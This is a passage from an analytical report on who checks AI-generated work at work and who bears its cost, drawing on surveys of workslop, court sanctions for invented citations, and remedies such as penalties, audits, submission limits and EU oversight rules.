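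Fear of such judgements can make people do worse work. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on the job site Upwork to categorise images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch. An evaluator's opinion helped decide which 30% would be invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

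Workers in the second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and the workers were no more selective about when to follow the AI. Almog had told everyone that the evaluator was looking for people who would be accurate at this same task with the same AI, so relying on good advice should have counted in their favour. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew of their strong record on Upwork did not help.

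The workers mainly feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement, and they had some reason to. When Almog invited workers back to rate others, they marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI suggestions than for giving one wrong answer, even though the raters' pay depended only on how accurate their eventual partner was. Making AI use visible can therefore push people towards rejecting correct output, the opposite error to over-reliance.

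The penalty seems to shrink where almost everyone uses AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly labeled each piece's author as junior or senior and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, while the junior label lowered both. Of these engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code themselves.

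Some reviewers may have missed the AI label, which was part of a short message describing the change. But reviewers mentioned AI more often when the label was there, so some clearly saw it. The estimate is also precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the 9% that Acar and colleagues found. Butler and colleagues note that the penalty in that earlier study came from reviewers who had not adopted AI, with practically none from those who had, which fits their explanation.

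Not everyone expects the penalty to fade completely. Butler and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. The effect was smaller among people who viewed technology favourably, but it did not disappear. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to co-workers' AI-assisted performance, takes the middle position that as AI becomes standard, colleagues infer less about a person from their use of it and respond more to what they produce with it.

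That view fits the earlier Microsoft survey, in which some employees trusted co-workers less for passing on unchecked drafts. Together, the survey and the code-review experiment suggest that where AI use is normal, people lose their colleagues' trust more for failing to check the output than for using AI. A worker who checks would then have less to fear from being open about using AI.

The harm to the worker may go beyond a poor rating. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* finds that people give less help to a colleague they see as dependent on AI. Losing a more experienced colleague's help also makes checking harder for someone who already struggles to judge AI output.

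Workers can respond by hiding their use of AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, argues that they have a particular reason to do so because their next job depends on clients' public reviews. Hiding it protects the worker's reputation, but a client who thinks a person wrote the report has one less reason to look closely and may not check whether its sources exist.

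## Unpaid checking and the cost of unchecked output

Few employers record how long people spend checking AI output. Salaried staff are paid for this time, but because it isn't counted, checking takes time from other work or runs into the evening. Open-source maintainers and most peer reviewers do it unpaid. Estimates of the total therefore come from surveys, and the best-known ones were run by companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

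### Time that users spend on their own output

For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. The researchers use "botsitting" to mean everything people do to make AI usable. Respondents reported spending 6.4 hours a week on it.

| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
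| Giving the AI context it lacks | 2.3 |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 |
| Debugging | 1.7 |
| Cleaning up and switching between tools | 0.2 |

Only the second activity is mainly checking. Debugging starts after someone has found a problem, and supplying context happens before there is any output to check. The 6.4-hour figure is about three times the time people spend checking AI output.

The same workers said that AI saved them roughly 11 hours a week. In *The hidden work of making AI usable*, the software company Glean, whose research institute ran the survey, concludes that more than half of this time "comes back in another form". That is correct only if respondents didn't subtract botsitting time from their estimates, and some may already have done so. Eleven hours is also about seven times the saving Korean workers reported to the Bank of Korea. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that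 their sample has more heavy AI users and technology workers than the general workforce, which may explain part of the difference.

Glean sells software that connects AI tools to a company's own information, so it benefits from the finding that supplying context takes the most time. One result in the survey counts against treating all botsitting as waste. People who said AI had improved both the speed and quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% among those who benefited least.

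The time people spend checking is only part of what they lose. Participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use LLMs regularly, assumed that output was wrong until they had checked it. One compared answers from several chatbots open at once. Others stopped using an LLM for tasks it could probably do, because they would have had to check the result, and so lost whatever help it might have given.

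How much people edit a draft reveals little about whether they checked it. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026 and found that they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed the American public in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. These findings are compatible because a careful reader who finds nothing wrong leaves the text as it was.

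### Passing the check to a colleague

In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Mary Tate and Haibo Yang of Victoria University of Wellington describe a new division of labour in offices. People who are good at prompting produce proposals and reports, sometimes on subjects they know little about, and send them to an expert for a "sanity check". Tate and Yang say the author's share of the work on a document has fallen from about 80% to less than 20%, and the reviewer does the rest.

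A reviewer's share of the total time spent on a report can rise without the reviewer doing more work. Suppose a report took its author 40 hours and its reviewer 10. If AI cuts the author's time to two hours and the reviewer still needs 10, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 83%. The reviewer is worse off if each report needs more correction or if more reports arrive. Tate and Yang describe both. An author can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the reviewer then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. If that author sends five reports instead of one, a reviewer who needs 10 hours for each has 50 hours of work.

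Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes approve documents without fully checking them. Tate and Yang also report burnout and high turnover among experts, and warn that when an expert leaves, the replacement may be a junior colleague who trusts AI more and signs off faster. Their evidence comes from an industry panel and conversations with organisations, which is enough to establish that some reviewers work like this, but not how many. The 80/20 split is a rough description that nobody has measured.

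Some senders openly leave the checking to the recipient. In a survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, one Microsoft employee complained about documents labelled as AI-generated with a request to verify them, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Other employees had asked a colleague a question and got back an answer from a chatbot they could have consulted themselves. Kelly Cashin, a freelance product designer, told The Guardian about asking colleagues to explain a confusing message and hearing that they weren't sure what the AI had meant. The recipient then has to work out the meaning alone, because the sender doesn't know it either.

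Involving several people does not guarantee that any of them checks the output. Hinds and colleagues describe a lawsuit against Walmart in which the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a motion citing eight cases that an AI had invented. One lawyer had used the tool, and the rest of the team approved the motion, presumably each assuming that someone else had looked up the cases.

### Volunteers and tutors

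No employer pays volunteers for the extra hours. The organisers of BOSC, a conference on open-source software for biology, noticed the change in their 2026 submissions. In *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026), they argue that giving volunteer reviewers still more of the work would be unhealthy and unsustainable. They had an AI check routine matters, such as whether a project had an open-source licence and whether the software ran, and left judgements about relevance to people. Reviewers who used the results welcomed the help, but the organisers describe only their experience and give no measurement of the hours saved.

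Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) seldom saw citations as a major concern until AI-generated ones became common. Review procedures give little attention to checking them, and the reviewers hesitated to leave the task to an AI whose judgements they could not trust. If a paper has 40 references and each takes two minutes to look up, three reviewers working separately need four hours in total, while the author could check them all once in 80 minutes.

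A volunteer can refuse to check work, as open-source maintainers do when they leave a stranger's pull request waiting. This saves the volunteer time, but contributors who checked their work carefully wait in the same queue as those who didn't.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), which examines AI-written study materials in a university course, favours having a named tutor check them before release rather than leaving this to students. The argument is strongest for large courses. If a tutor takes three hours to check the materials for 300 students, that is 36 seconds per student. Students are also worse at finding errors because they are still learning the subject. But many tutors are graduate students on insecure contracts, and if the university doesn't include those three hours in their workload, its saving comes from their unpaid work. The study therefore recommends logging the time spent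 on checks and the changes made, which would also reveal a decline in checking before it affected students.

### The $9 million estimate

The most widely quoted figures on the cost to recipients come from BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Social Media Lab at Stanford University. They surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of them had received workslop in the past month. Each incident took nearly two hours to deal with, and the cost came to $186 a month for each affected employee. According to Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, the researchers calculated the $186 from the time people reported and their self-reported salaries. For a company of 10,000 people, the annual cost is

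$186 × 12 × 10,000 × 0.40 = $8,928,000

or about $9 million. The 40% is easy to lose. An article by Katie Jacobs for the accountancy body ACCA describes the $186 as a cost per employee, without saying that it applies only to affected ones. At that rate the total would be $22.3 million.

An incident lasting an hour and 56 minutes would cost $186 only if the recipient earned $96 an hour, so the average recipient probably deals with more than one a month. *Workslop*, a research paper on the survey, puts the total at about 3.4 hours a month for each recipient, which works out at 1.8 incidents and $55 an hour. The Guardian also gives 3.4 hours a month, but its estimate of $8.1 million is slightly lower.

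If 40% of employees each spend 3.4 hours a month, the average across the whole workforce is about 1.4 hours, or less than 1% of working time. The total sounds large partly because a company of 10,000 people earning $55 an hour pays more than $1.1 billion a year in wages. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, AI users reported spending 2.2 hours a week supervising output, or about 9.5 hours a month. The two surveys covered different people, but they suggest that users' own checking takes far more time than cleaning up after colleagues.

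Also, not all of the two hours is due to AI. Alex Liebscher, a scientist at BetterUp, told Jacobs that recipients spend about 20 minutes more than they would if the sender hadn't used AI. If the other 96 minutes would have been necessary anyway, AI is responsible for roughly a sixth of the total, and the $9 million falls to about $1.5 million, before subtracting any time the sender saved.

BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* words the comparison differently, describing the two hours as about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. This could mean that the recipient spent 116 minutes on a job that would have taken the sender 96. Who loses depends on which reading is correct.

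| | Recipient would have needed 96 minutes anyway | Sender would have needed 96 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's extra time | 20 minutes | Up to 116 minutes |
| Sender's saving | Unknown | Up to 96 minutes |
| Company's net loss | At most 20 minutes | Around 20 minutes, plus the sender's time with the AI |

On either reading, $9 million greatly overstates what the company loses because of AI. On the second, though, it is a reasonable estimate of how much work has moved from senders to recipients. The recipient loses most of a morning, but the company barely notices work moving between two employees, which may be why it does little to stop it. The company does lose more if the recipient is paid more than the sender, and BetterUp found that 54% of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5% of other employees.

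The survey could also overstate how long a typical incident takes. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. If that amounted to only 1.8 incidents a month, they received about a dozen pieces of work a month, which is very few for an office job. They probably ignored or quickly fixed most workslop and remembered the worst cases when asked about time. Hinds and colleagues found a much shorter average of 19 to 23 minutes for each clean-up of AI-assisted work, although their question may have included corrections too small to count as workslop.

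Recipients also have to guess whether AI produced what they received, so the survey probably counts some ordinary bad work as workslop. Failing to notice an error may be more expensive, but the survey records no cost when a recipient spends no time repairing a faulty report, even if the company then acts on it. BetterUp calls its estimate a floor because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover, but unnoticed errors are a better reason to think the true cost of unchecked work could be higher.

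BetterUp has a commercial interest in the result. It uses the figures to promote its coaching platform, and it offers to develop the protective factors it highlights, such as trust within teams and a confident attitude to AI. Its publications also give different sample sizes, 1,004 and 1,150, while *Workslop* uses 962. The share of people who received workslop is between 38% and 40% in all of them, so the differences in sample size matter less than the 20-minute figure.

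### Deloitte and Shopify

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the invented references that led to the partial refund for Deloitte Australia's unchecked report. He was not paid for this work, which Deloitte's clients would expect the price to include.

A lack of skill probably does not explain the invented references. Checking whether a cited paper exists usually takes a few minutes and no expertise in the subject, and a large consulting firm employs many people who could do it. The team may have been short of time, but the firm decided how much time to give them.

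*Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, had warned that unreviewed AI output was leaving co-workers with extra work. A year and a half earlier, Lütke had told employees that reflexive use of AI was now a baseline expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. An employee who sends a long AI-written document meets that expectation, and has little reason to spend another hour on the document unless the company also asks whether colleagues could use it.

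Southern also reports that demand for cleaning up AI output is rising on freelance marketplaces, and Nolan describes freelancers who charge premium rates for it. When a company hires a freelancer to repair a draft, a manager can compare the invoice with the saving from using AI. The company may never find out what it pays for the same repair if a colleague does it, because the money is part of that person's salary.

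### Could the senders have checked?

Many people admit to sending workslop, but the share depends heavily on the question.

| What people admitted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the AI-generated work they sent colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality | 53% | BetterUp |
| Sending AI-generated content of that kind, among people using AI at work | 18% | Axios |
| At least half of the AI-generated work they sent was like that | About 10% | Niederhoffer and colleagues |
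| Sometimes delivering AI-generated work they couldn't explain | 41% | Hinds and colleagues |
| Knowingly delivering AI output they believed was wrong | 12% | Hinds and colleagues |

The 18% in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) and the 53% both come from the BetterUp and Stanford research. They may differ because of how the researchers asked the question. For the 53%, the researchers asked people how much of their AI-generated work was poor and counted everyone who gave an answer above zero, including anyone who had sent a single bad email. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) report in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* that 10% said at least half of it was poor.

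None of the first four figures shows that the sender could have done better. People may have realised only later that their work was bad, and someone who can't explain a document may lack the knowledge to check it. The 12%, however, had already found a reason to think the output was wrong, so they were able to detect the error, although some may have lacked the time or skill to correct it.

Hinds and colleagues report a much higher figure, 69%, for what they call "botshitting". That figure is a poor measure of how many people skip checks, because it includes anyone who uses an AI tool their employer hasn't approved, even if they check every line of its output.

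According to Niederhoffer and colleagues, the main reason people give for sending poor work is that they are stretched too thin. That is a capacity limit for the sender, but employers choose workloads and deadlines. They blame management partly for this reason and partly because 41% of respondents said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI but given no detailed instructions. One executive said their company valued the quantity and use of AI more than its quality. The executive was describing an incentive limit, which more time alone would not remove.

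*Workslop* found that people sent more workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say over how they used it, worked where the organisation encouraged AI, or did not feel safe speaking up. As with the Greek teachers who overrated an algorithm, high trust can make a check seem pointless. An employee who can't safely admit to being overloaded may send a polished draft because asking for another day feels riskier. These associations come from a single survey, and the causation could run the other way. For example, people who have sent bad work may feel less safe discussing it.

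In Glean's survey, 74% of workers whose employers measured only productivity admitted to botshitting, compared with 64% of those whose employers also measured quality. This fits the incentive view, but most people still admitted to it when quality counted, and companies that measure quality probably differ in other ways, such as staffing. Tiredness was more strongly associated with botshitting. Among workers who felt worn out by AI, 95% admitted to it, compared with 55% of the rest, which resembles what code reviewers report about fatigue. Both comparisons rely on the survey's broad definition of botshitting.

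Recipients in the BetterUp and Stanford research said they had received workslop from an average of 2.2 colleagues, about one in five of the people they regularly worked with. Many of those who admitted sending it may do so rarely, with a smaller group causing most of the trouble, so the admissions don't mean that half the workforce is careless.

### When the checker is there to take the blame

The writer Cory Doctorow argues that the person who checks an AI's work is often there to take the blame for its mistakes. On this view, a company that replaces most of a team with AI keeps one person to approve the output, at a pace that makes careful review impossible. If something goes wrong, the company can blame the person who approved it.

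Tate and Yang's account gives this some support. They note that organisations want a person in the loop for legal and reputational reasons, because an AI system can't be held accountable. They also quote a senior manager at a multinational who planned to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the remaining engineers have to approve everything the full team used to produce, each will be accountable for four times as much work.

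Madeleine Elish, who studies how people and automated systems share control, had earlier described a similar pattern in aviation and self-driving cars and called it a "moral crumple zone". The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure partly outside their control. Karl de Fine Licht of Chalmers University of Technology applies the idea to office work in *AI Workslop*. The employee who sent a bad document is easy to identify, while the manager who set the deadline and the targets is less visible.

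When employees take the blame for errors, checking can get weaker even if nobody plans it. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm that can shift some of its loss from errors onto an employee spends less on checks, which leaves the employee even less time to find the errors.

Doctorow's argument goes too far as a general description of checkers. BOSC's reviewers and the tutors in the university study can reject or rewrite what they check, and a check that catches errors is useful no matter who is blamed for the ones it misses. Workers also shift blame to the AI. Hinds and colleagues report that when AI-generated work fails, 40% of workers blame the AI and 29% blame themselves, and that 28% have blamed AI for a mistake they made. To tell whether a particular checker is there for show, one can ask how long they have for each item and what happens when they reject one. A checker who has two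 minutes for a 50-page report and a manager who objects to delays can do little except approve it.

### When sending workslop is wrong

Since poor output doesn't prove that the sender withheld effort, de Fine Licht doesn't treat workslop as another word for slacking. Whether sending it is wrong depends mainly on the harm it does, which de Fine Licht assesses with four considerations:

- **Severity:** Costing a colleague a few minutes matters much less than misleading someone who is about to make an important decision.
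- **Avoidability:** The harm counts for more if the sender could have prevented it at modest cost, for example by looking up a reference.
- **Redundancy:** It counts for less if the work would have been just as bad without AI, perhaps because the instructions made no sense.
- **Harm and benefit:** A benefit to the sender does not cancel an equal harm to somebody else.

Sending workslop is wrong when it adds a substantial burden that the sender could reasonably have prevented. It is permissible when the harm is minor, when working conditions make it practically unavoidable, or when colleagues have agreed to treat AI drafts as starting points. For example, it is wrong for an analyst with an hour to spare to forward an unchecked forecast, but it may not be wrong if the analyst's manager demands ten forecasts by noon. Even then, there is still some reason against it.

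How much a sender is to blame for the harm unchecked output causes depends partly on how easily they could have avoided it. An incentive limit gives little excuse, because a sender who had the time and skill to check but saw no personal benefit in it could easily have avoided the harm. A capacity limit gives a better excuse, though not always a complete one, because a sender who can't judge the output may still be able to say so or decline to use AI for the task.

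The fourth consideration is more controversial. De Fine Licht gives the example of a worker who saves 30 minutes but causes an hour of corrections for a colleague. That case is easy to judge because together they lose half an hour. Suppose instead that the worker saves two hours and the colleague loses one. A company that pays for both people's time would welcome the exchange, but de Fine Licht's principle counts against it unless the colleague consents or the saved time prevents something serious. The principle seems right for two people with equal workloads. It is less convincing when one person's job is to review the other's drafts, because the reviewer has in some sense already agreed to the work, though they may not have agreed to five times as much.

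De Fine Licht argues that sending workslop is morally required in rare cases. It must prevent a greater harm, such as severe burnout or the collapse of several important tasks, and the sender must have no less harmful option. It also must not expose outsiders to serious risk. An exhausted clinician therefore has no duty to let an AI draft patient notes unchecked, because patients haven't agreed to the risk and can't easily absorb it. The same reasoning rules out an unverified legal filing that could ruin a client's case, regardless of any court penalty.

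The permitted and required cases are most persuasive when the sender tells colleagues that the draft is rough. But workslop is supposed to look adequate when it isn't, and a clearly labelled rough draft misleads nobody, so it is arguably not workslop at all. A label also doesn't settle whether sending the draft was acceptable, as the Microsoft employee's complaint about subcontracting shows, because the recipient still has to agree to do the checking.

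Even when sending workslop is wrong, the sender may not deserve blame. De Fine Licht holds that people deserve blame only if they had enough control over what they did and could reasonably have known what it would cause. An impossible deadline reduces the sender's control, and poor training makes the consequences harder to foresee. Delegating to an AI may also make the harm harder to notice. De Fine Licht cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people were much more willing to have a machine cheat for them if they could give it a vague goal instead of an explicit instruction. Someone who types "draft the report" is not cheating, but may likewise feel little responsibility for claims they never chose to make.

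Managers will often be more responsible, because they decide how much work people have, what counts as good performance and whether anyone has time to check AI output. They can have excuses too, such as a limited budget or orders from above. But they can't plausibly claim ignorance for long if they keep hearing that staff spend their mornings fixing AI drafts.

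## Remedies and the limit each one addresses

Employers can use penalties, audits and rewards to give staff more reason to check AI drafts, assuming that staff could find the errors if they tried. If employers think staff are willing to check but unable to, they can make checking easier with extra reviewers, training and limits on volume. A remedy aimed at the wrong limit wastes money, and it sometimes leads people to hide their use of AI or turn down work they could have done well.

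### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a check takes $15 worth of a worker's time, 5% of outputs contain an error, and a checker catches 80% of errors. A check then prevents an error 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.8). If the worker pays a penalty only when somebody traces an error back to them, the smallest penalty that makes checking worthwhile is

penalty = cost of a check / (error rate × share caught × share traced)

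If every error is traced, this comes to 15 / 0.04 = $375, so checking pays only if the worker's penalty for an error exceeds that amount. If one error in ten is traced, the penalty must exceed $3,750. Both figures would be higher if the formula included the effort of correcting an error.

| Situation | Every error traced | One in ten traced |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $375 | $3,750 |
| The AI errs 1% of the time | $1,875 | $18,750 |
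| A check takes $60 worth of time | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| The checker catches 10% of errors | $3,000 | $30,000 |

The last two rows describe capacity limits. An employer could in theory overcome them with a big enough penalty, but few employees could pay $30,000, and no penalty works on someone who catches no errors. That person can only avoid the penalty by not using the AI, refusing the task or hiding how they did it.

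Penalties can also be too high. If an error does $2,000 of damage in total, a $15 check prevents $80 of damage on average and is well worth making. If the error does $200 of damage, the same check prevents only $8 on average. A worker who faces a $4,000 penalty for each traced error, with one error in ten traced, will make the check in both cases, wasting $7 in the second.

### Audits, planted errors and credit

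Random audits raise the share of errors that are traced, so the penalty can be smaller. Under the table's assumptions, an audit also costs $15 per output and catches 80% of errors.

| Penalty | Errors that must be traced | Outputs to audit | Audit cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 75% | 94% | $14.06 |
| $1,000 | 37.5% | 47% | $7.03 |
| $5,000 | 7.5% | 9% | $1.41 |

Audits are cheap only when the penalty is large, and they take up the time of people who could otherwise be checking. With a $500 penalty, for example, the employer might as well have the auditor check everything. But audits do help show whether people are unable to check or unrewarded for it. If auditors find as many errors in the work of people who spend a long time checking as in everyone else's, a stricter penalty probably won't help.

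An employer can also plant known errors in the work and count how many the checker finds. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by adding pictures of weapons to images of real luggage. Planting works especially well when real errors are rare. Suppose the AI errs 1% of the time, one real error in ten is traced, and the employer plants errors in another 4% of outputs. The employer knows where all the planted errors are, and the checker can't tell them from real ones. If the penalty for missing either kind is the same, it has to be only about $457, compared with $18,750 without planted errors.

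Planted errors have to resemble the real ones. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted five kinds of citation error in excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether AI models could find them. GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, caught every non-existent case but only 18.2% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. An employer who planted only non-existent cases would have thought this checker caught everything. Before a client sees the work, someone also has to remove every planted error the checker missed.

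Rewarding people for the errors they catch avoids the problem of tracing errors, because the finder reports them. With the starting values, a reward of $375 per error makes the check worthwhile and costs the employer an average of $15 per output. But it encourages trivial complaints, and workers who check their own drafts could insert errors and then "find" them. Targeted bonuses pay for independent work only where the AI is unsure, so someone must know in advance where that is. If the checker lacks skill, a reward works no better than a penalty, but unlike a penalty it gives nobody a reason to hide their use of AI.

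### Court penalties for invented citations

Courts provide the best record of what happens when people are penalized for not checking output. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such decisions. He mainly counts cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so the database leaves out errors that no court noticed. It had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

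Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took these American figures from the database:

| Year | Cases | With a monetary penalty | Referred for discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 37 | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 | 59 |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 58 | 21 |

Of the 97 penalties in 2025, 37 were between $1,000 and $5,000, the most common range. Ten were under $100 and four over $50,000. The largest in the United States is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a vendor's page that links to the court orders. The court charged $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight sets of false quotations, a total of $15,500. The other $94,704.38 was for legal fees.

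The average fine for a lawyer who is caught is smaller than these amounts, because most lawyers who are caught are not fined. Lawyers were responsible for 208 of the cases from 2025, and at most 97 of those led to a monetary penalty. If a typical penalty is $3,000, a lawyer who is caught pays about $1,400 on average. With the starting values, fines alone would justify a $15 check only if courts or opponents noticed more than about 27% of errors. If they noticed 10%, the other consequences of being caught would have to cost the lawyer the equivalent of another $2,350 on average to justify the check.

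For many lawyers, the penalties for filing unchecked output are probably large enough to make checking worthwhile. Courts have suspended lawyers, removed them from cases and reported them to their licensing bodies. However, some of the loss falls on the client. In Couvrette, the court permanently dismissed the client's claims, and Nebraska's Supreme Court dismissed a divorce appeal.

Judges doubt that small fines work. A federal court in Alabama wrote in 2025 that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred lawyers enough, and an appeals court wrote in March 2026 that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate." The rising number of cases seems to support them, but more lawyers were also using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year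 earlier. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, so we can't tell from the number of cases whether any given filing has become more or less likely to contain invented material.

The number of cases may now be falling, though late additions to the database could change the recent counts. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from before 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database at about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added some 230 older cases since then. Similar additions could shrink or erase the fall of 86 between the first and third quarters. Decisions also lag behind filings. In one Oregon case, opposing lawyers pointed out the invented citations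 in April 2025, and the court imposed its $10,000 penalty in March 2026.

The number of recorded cases in Britain is still rising. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases by early September, and Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 eight weeks later. This count, too, depends on when Lee finds the cases.

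If the worldwide fall is real, penalties may not be the reason. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Liu and colleagues, however, found no steady improvement in ChatGPT's free models up to GPT-5.1, which invented 6.57% of its legal citations. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1. Other errors can also persist when fewer cases are invented. In a California appeal, most of the cited cases were real, but 21 of the 23 quotations from them in the opening brief were false. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT to improve the brief and other AI tools to check it, but filed the result without reading it.

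That lawyer could have found the errors by opening the cases, so a penalty addresses the right limit. This is less true of people who represent themselves, who accounted for 405 of the 668 American cases in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that one told a New York court they had no access to specialised legal resources. Judges there mostly spare such people large fines, which is fair but gives them little new reason or ability to check. Liu and colleagues recommend free access to all court opinions, and point to Canada, where a free national database lets anyone check whether a case exists.

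Lawyers may face a capacity limit too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) found that 90% of the firms in 114 American cases involving lawyers were small or solo practices. Such firms have fewer colleagues to check a brief and may not pay for the best databases. But they are also very common, so the figure is only weak evidence of a capacity limit.

Courts have also begun, in effect, to reward lawyers for catching errors by making the offender pay the other side's fees. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Such orders give opposing lawyers a reason to check citations, but they do nothing for court staff, who don't bill for that work.

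### Fewer items, more reviewers and better evidence

If a reviewer has time to check only half of 36 items, the employer could accept only 18 items, add a second reviewer, or use training and better evidence to halve the time each check takes. Any of these would let the team check every item it accepts, but none would help with a reviewer who skims so they can get back to writing.

**Limits on submissions** protect reviewers' time directly. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health began accepting at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. That year the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. This rule moves the checking to journals and conferences without reducing the total. Some open-source reviewers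 refuse PRs above a certain length, and Charlotin records that a Maryland federal court set page limits for a self-represented litigant.

A limit on submissions also affects the author's incentives. Someone allowed only six applications has more reason to prepare each one carefully than someone who can send any number. Limits can therefore help even if the problem is careless authors. However, they restrict careful and careless authors alike, and people can get around them by splitting a change into smaller ones or submitting under a colleague's name.

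Disclosure rules are a milder remedy. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to say how they used AI, and many open-source policies require a person to be involved in AI-written contributions. A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote a passage can check it more closely, but only if they have time. Disclosure also penalises people who are honest about using AI, because colleagues often think less of those who use it. The Fifth Circuit, an American appeals court, considered making lawyers certify their use of AI but decided that existing rules were enough, since lawyers must already verify their citations whether or not they used AI.

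Journals and preprint servers have not kept up even with errors that are easy to check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of these. Looking up all 111 million references by hand would take about 3.7 million hours, at two minutes each.

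**Evidence supplied by the author** helps most with checks of this kind. An author who has read a source can add a link and the relevant passage in seconds, which saves each reader the search and lets software confirm that the source exists. Developers also rated authors' explanations among the most helpful measures in code review. But an LLM can write a convincing explanation too. If authors get credit for evidence that nobody opens, reviewers have more to read without being better able to tell what is true.

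**More reviewers** help when the existing ones are short of time and the new ones know the subject. Otherwise an extra reviewer may just sign without checking. In a Mississippi case in June 2026, two local lawyers had not reviewed filings that out-of-town colleagues had prepared with AI. The court removed them from the case and fined them $1,000 each. A Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Sparing someone who had no time to read the brief is reasonable, but it gives firms a reason to send documents late.

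**Training** helps people who don't know what to look for. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes its failure at a firm that had written rules for using AI and had trained over 200 people. The lawyer at fault chaired the firm's subcommittee on AI. When the lawyer learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist, the lawyer deleted only the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court made the lawyer pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm. The lawyer evidently knew about the risk and still didn't reread the cases, though one failure among over 200 trained people doesn't show that the training was useless.

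### What a legal duty to oversee requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education and credit. Most everyday use of an LLM to draft reports or emails falls outside it. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, companies that supply such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

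- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

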